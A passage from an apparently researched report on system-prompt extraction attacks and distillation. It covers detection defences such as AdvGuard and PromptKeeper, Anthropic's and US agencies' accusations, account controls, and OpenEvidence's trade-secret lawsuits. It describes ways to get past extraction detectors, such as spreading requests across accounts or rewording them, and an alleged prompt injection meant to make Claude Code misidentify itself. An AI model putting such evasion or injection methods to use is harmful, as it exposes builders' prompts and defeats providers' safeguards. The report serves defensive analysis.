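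2. AdvGuard links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough, and adds up the similarities in each linked group. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high totals.
3. A neural network examines how the messages in those groups connect, to separate attacks from honest work such as repeatedly editing a draft. If it finds an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

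The researchers tested AdvGuard on queries from four published attack tools, mixed with ordinary queries from five datasets that included maths problems, film reviews and reading questions. One query in ten was an attack. AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary queries. It caught at least 94% of the queries from LeakAgent, an attack tool trained by reinforcement learning, while two existing detectors that check messages one at a time caught about 35% and 72%. In tests with real multi-turn conversations, AdvGuard caught every attack and wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 3.4% of ordinary queries.

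These false alarm rates would matter more on a live service, where attacks are probably much rarer than one query in ten. If one query in 10,000 were an attack, a million queries would include 100 attacks and, at the 3.4% rate, about 34,000 false alarms. The lowest rates in the tests would produce hardly any false alarms, so the builder would need to measure the rate on its own customers' messages. AdvGuard also added an average of 33 milliseconds to each query.

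Nayan and colleagues also ran two attack tools against six set-ups. Each tool received the defended system's responses and could adapt to them. The table shows LeakAgent's results against Qwen 2.5, an open model.

| Safeguard | Prompts recovered whole, possibly within a longer text | Similarity to the true prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0.99 |
| Protective instructions before and after the user's message | 95% | 0.99 |
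| Output filter that removes copied text | 33% | 0.63 |
| Prompt obfuscation | 14% | 0.30 |
| AdvGuard | 9% | 0.25 |
| PromptKeeper | 3% | 0.21 |

This is a harder test than a fixed list of requests, and the protective instructions almost completely failed it. But Nayan and colleagues ran the tools as published. An attacker who knew how AdvGuard worked could spread the requests over several accounts, a case the study excludes, or vary the wording enough to keep AdvGuard from linking the messages.

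AdvGuard's main weakness is that its second and third stages begin only after at least 30 linked messages. Nayan and colleagues argue that successful extraction typically takes repeated refinement, but Sahu and colleagues often needed only one request. A single request would face only the first-stage classifier. That classifier caught at least 95% of attacks in tests on separate messages, but only 69% in the multi-turn conversations, where it also wrongly flagged up to 18% of ordinary queries. Nayan and colleagues did not test AdvGuard against output2prompt, which needs just four ordinary questions.

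### Valuable property or text that anyone may read

Researchers who build these safeguards usually treat the prompt as property. Jiang and colleagues argue that a prompt can be worth more to a company than the model, because competitors can often use the same model. *PSM* notes that people buy and sell prompts on marketplaces.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software security risks, says in its entry on system prompt leakage (LLM07:2025) that a system prompt should not contain secrets or be used to enforce permissions. Zhang and colleagues similarly write that "prompts are not secrets".

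Suppose Clerkwell's prompt contains a password for the shipping company's document archive and a rule that only managers may open salary contracts. A clerk who extracts the prompt gets the password. The clerk might also persuade the model to ignore the rule without seeing the prompt, so keeping the prompt secret would not protect the contracts. Under OWASP's approach, ordinary software outside the model would hold the password and check the clerk's role before fetching a document. Extracting the prompt would then reveal the rule but would not give the clerk access to the contracts.

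This approach removes much of the danger that the safeguard tests simulate. Sahu and colleagues, for example, planted confidential keys and internal variables in their test prompts, which OWASP would advise against. The approach is also more dependable than any of the safeguards above, since it still works after the whole prompt has leaked.

OWASP's advice does not stop a competitor from copying a well-written prompt, so a builder whose product depends on the prompt's wording still has a reason to use PromptKeeper or a proxy if it controls the model. The commercial harm from copying is still unclear. Li and colleagues tested copied chatbots only with general questions. They also tested copied agents on web tasks. The copies made with ExtraHerO reproduced a substantial share of the original agents' actions, while most of the others reproduced none. Neither test measured lost business. Most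 builders should first move secrets and permission checks out of the prompt.

### Providers that publish their prompts

Publishing a prompt removes the need to extract it. Anthropic publishes the core prompts of its Claude apps, but not the tool descriptions or the prompt versions it uses when web search is on.

xAI publishes Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Grok 4.1 Fast also disclosed its prompt to Zheng and colleagues without resistance, which they interpret as a deliberate choice by the company.

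Publishing a system prompt lets users see the rules that an assistant follows and gives researchers a text to check extractions against. Researchers can also use extractions to check whether a company uses the prompt it published. The text that Zheng and colleagues extracted from Grok contained the same design principle about truthfulness and the same product information as xAI's published version. This suggests that xAI was using something close to the published text, although the comparison cannot rule out an added or missing rule.

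Publishing a prompt also lets attackers study its exact wording. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows more detailed answers in an educational context, which an attacker could exploit by claiming to be a teacher. Publication therefore makes sense only if the rules still work when everyone knows them, as OWASP's advice also requires.

A provider that publishes its system prompts discloses only the text it wrote. Anthropic's published prompts, for example, do not include the instructions that a law firm's software supplier has added to Claude, so the supplier's customers would still have to ask for those instructions or try to extract them.

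## Company, government and court records of extraction through accounts

Most public records of people opening accounts to extract something from a hosted model concern distillation. Distillation copies a model's behaviour, not its width, parameter count or hidden instructions, so these records are not evidence that anyone has obtained those things. The main exception is a group of American lawsuits over a medical AI assistant's system prompt.

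The distillation records still help in judging the risk because they show who uses such accounts, at what scale, and which controls providers apply. The accusers wrote most of these records and have published little of the underlying data.

### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic published the most detailed report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, on 23 February 2026. The company accused three Chinese AI developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

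| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts asked for, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grades for other answers, and censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies got access through commercial resellers that held large numbers of fraudulent accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 at once.

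Anthropic does not describe any prompts about Claude's size or system prompt, but it says Moonshot later tried to recover Claude's reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. A model can read both its system prompt and its reasoning trace, and the provider may withhold either from the user. But a reasoning trace is different for every question, so recovering one reveals little about other customers.

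Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It matched the metadata of some requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The metadata match is stronger evidence, since ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly. Anthropic did not publish the logs, so outsiders cannot check either observation.

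In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to the two senior members of the US Senate Banking Committee. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen AI lab had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Anthropic called the campaign the largest known attack of its kind on the company. Freifeld (2026) reported the letter for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

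Those figures work out to about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. A developer using a coding assistant can easily send more than that. Traffic was probably uneven, but the low average explains why providers look for groups of accounts as well as heavy individual users.

### The US agencies' advisory

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction.

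The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data extracted from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, and that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 had already come out early that year. The dates may be wrong, or the data may have gone into later DeepSeek models. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open model that anyone can download and run without an OpenAI account.

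The agencies say that MiniMax used prompt injection to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. By their account, the aim was to change how the agent identified itself, which is different from reading its hidden prompt.

### Replies from the accused

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters in June. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory either, according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model 'distillation'*.

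China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technology. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that the Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry also promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies on these grounds.

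Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate, and says it distils its own models into smaller ones. The dispute is therefore partly about facts, such as who controlled the accounts, and partly about whether a company may train on the answers of a rival's model without permission.

In July 2026, before the agencies published their advisory, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that some independent researchers also saw a lack of evidence for the claims about Kimi K3, and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. A model's resemblance to Claude is weak evidence of distillation by itself, because text written by Claude is now common on the public web. Account records are better evidence, but Anthropic and the agencies hold them.

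### Controls on accounts

Regional limits and identity checks apply before an account sends any prompts. Anthropic refuses commercial service to companies in China and to their subsidiaries elsewhere. After the February campaigns, it tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says fraudsters used most often. Payment details can also help link accounts, as Anthropic found that those it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods.

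Rate limits cap how much one account can use, but they do less against a large group of accounts. If a provider allowed each account only 100 requests a day, 25,000 accounts could still send 2.5 million a day, almost four times the daily average that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's operators.

Providers therefore also monitor behaviour. The agencies' warning signs include round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost at once, and groups of accounts that act together, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Anthropic's example is a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same skill, suggest that somebody is collecting training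 data.

Linking accounts in this way raises privacy concerns because a provider has to compare the prompts of unrelated customers. Carlini and colleagues warned of serious privacy risks when they considered pooling queries across accounts to protect a model's last layer.

The comparison can also extend across companies. Anthropic says that it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities, and the agencies recommend that all providers do so. The White House had already promised to help. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April 2026 memo in which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign actors of industrial-scale distillation. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the government planned to share information with American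 AI companies and help them coordinate. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would worry Chinese developers much.

A provider that suspects an account can ban it or quietly make its answers less useful. The agencies recommend subtly changing the answers, and Help Net Security reports that the options include switching suspected accounts to a less capable model without telling their users.

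Unannounced changes would also affect the measurements described in earlier sections. A researcher who sends thousands of similar prompts to estimate a model's size could look like someone distilling it. If the provider moved that account to a weaker model, the estimate would describe that model rather than the one other customers use. The researcher could check for this by repeating some questions from an account with ordinary usage. An honest customer flagged by mistake might never learn why the answers got worse.

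### What the fall of 90 to 99% measures

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic claimed in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that its defences had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%, though it called the evidence early.

Anthropic says distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. That is a cut of 90% to 99%. The figure excludes ordinary answers, which a rival can still train on, although Anthropic considers reasoning the most valuable material.

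The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three sets of measures:

- Anthropic restricts how reasoning data can move between accounts. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning it produced, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.
- A two-stage classifier blocks requests that try to extract reasoning.
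- Persistent abusers face bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

KultureGeek notes that the measurement is Anthropic's own, covers only its platform and has had no independent audit. The total would also leave out any extraction campaign that Anthropic did not recognise. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company does not know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

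The restrictions affect honest customers. Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to each request, a company that sends a million requests could have up to 1,000 of them wrongly blocked. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude produced no answer. Clubic reports that several developers had to change their software to suit the new restrictions. Anthropic also says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

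In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI describes an internal test of its defences in which automated attackers adapted their requests to recover reasoning that the model had produced for an earlier prompt. The attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

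The OpenAI test is the closest to prompt extraction in the distillation records because it measured whether a model outputs text that the provider wants to withhold. It suggests that a provider can sharply reduce such leaks when it controls both the training and the filters. However, it did not test system prompts, and an application builder who rents the model cannot train the model or the provider's classifiers.

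### Contract law and export controls

Anthropic and the agencies both say the distillation campaigns broke the providers' terms of use. Such a breach gives a provider clear grounds to close an account, but suing for damages is harder if the account is in a false name or belongs to a reseller, because the company that ends up with the data may never have accepted the terms.

Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune in June that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Anthropic calls the practice illicit, but whether training on a rival's answers breaks any law, as well as the contract, is a separate question, which the investment firm Variant discusses in *License to Distill*.

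System prompts raise a different legal question because a company may try to protect a prompt's specific text as a trade secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because others do not know it and cannot easily discover it by proper means. Under the Act, misrepresentation is an improper means, but reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by studying it) is not.

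### OpenEvidence's lawsuits

OpenEvidence, an American company whose AI assistant answers medical questions, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical in a Massachusetts federal court on 26 February 2025. In its complaint, OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway and one of its co-founders had repeatedly tried to make the assistant reveal its full prompt, including the examples inside it.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence restricted non-medical use of its service and alleged that Pathway got past the restriction by impersonating a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida. OpenEvidence alleged dozens of attempts.

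Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reported that lawyers were most interested in OpenEvidence's trade-secret claim, though the company also alleged computer fraud, breach of contract and hacking to reach copyrighted material. If a model's instructions are easy to extract, that may show they were never secret, according to Bloomberg Law's copy of the article. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) raised the same question and also asked what difference improper access makes.

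There are reasonable arguments for and against treating a system prompt as a trade secret. A company that refuses requests for its prompt, filters answers and admits only verified professionals has taken real steps to keep the text secret, and the law requires only reasonable measures. But a prompt that any customer can get by asking is easy to discover, and questioning a product looks much like reverse engineering. A customer who used false credentials would have a weaker reverse-engineering defence, because false credentials are a form of misrepresentation. Clerkwell, the imagined contract assistant, would have a weaker claim than OpenEvidence if it gave a trial licence to anyone with an e-mail address.

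Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Pathway Medical, Inc. et al* (2025) reported in June 2025 that Pathway had asked the judge to dismiss the case, calling it an attempt to thwart competition that relied solely on speculation. Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* says that the suit ended shortly after OpenEvidence filed it, and contrasts it with cases decided on the merits. This implies that the court never decided whether the prompt was a trade secret or whether Pathway had done what OpenEvidence alleged.

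OpenEvidence brought two similar cases in June 2025. It sued Doximity, another competitor, in Massachusetts, again alleging that executives had impersonated authorised users, as Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law* explains. It also sued the company behind Vera Health in California. The parties settled several months later on undisclosed terms, according to *OpenEvidence vs Vera Health*, a post on iatroX's company blog.

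These suits allege attempts to extract a prompt, but they do not establish that any attempt succeeded. They may still affect how companies protect their products. Steptoe, another law firm, says trade-secret law seems to suit the hidden parts of AI models better than patents do, since patents work best for inventions that others can reverse-engineer. It adds that the OpenEvidence disputes show those parts may be easier to reach than developers assume.

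### What researchers may do

Researchers who study extraction can be bound by the same contract terms as competitors. Disclosure programmes, which invite outsiders to report security flaws, usually offer some legal protection to people who stay within published limits. Those limits typically let researchers test their own accounts, but require them to leave other people's data alone, stop once they have demonstrated the flaw and report it before publishing.

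A programme for reporting flaws in a provider's website or software may exclude attempts to obtain a system prompt or measure a model. Researchers therefore need to check the current scope and ask for written permission if it does not clearly cover their test. Permission to test a provider's model does not cover an assistant that another company has built on it.

Two extraction studies offer useful precedents for involving providers. Carlini and colleagues worked with OpenAI's permission, and Gu and colleagues gave providers time to respond before publishing their cache audit.

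In February, Anthropic responded to fraud by tightening access through security research programmes and other routes, so honest researchers should now expect to have to prove who they are.

### Extractions that need only a few messages

Controls that look for high volume suit distillation, which requires many answers, but prompt extraction can take far fewer requests. The complaint against Pathway concerned dozens of attempts, and laboratory attacks have often needed only one request. An ordinary user can send that many messages in a morning, so a threshold low enough to catch these attacks would flag a large share of honest customers.

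Architecture estimates vary more in how many requests they need. NightVision's billions of requests would stand out on any service, but Li's 1,400 factual questions could look like a small test of a chatbot.

When a clerk at the shipping company questions Clerkwell, the request reaches the model provider through the builder's account, mixed with requests from Clerkwell's other customers. The provider has the classifiers and staff to investigate abuse, but it may not know which clerk sent which message. The builder knows who sent each message, and its prompt is at risk, but a small software firm is unlikely to have comparable detection systems.

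Controls that examine each message's content are a better match. Anthropic and OpenAI now use them to protect reasoning, and the PromptKeeper and AdvGuard tests show that similar methods can protect some system prompts, at least against attackers who ask for the text. Neither company reports results for the instructions that application builders write.

Identity checks can help even when an extraction is small, because they make it harder to use a false name and give the company someone to hold responsible. Ordinary logs can help too. In its complaint, OpenEvidence quotes the messages it attributes to Pathway, so it had kept a record of them. Such records let a builder investigate afterwards, but if the model did repeat its prompt, the competitor will already have the text.
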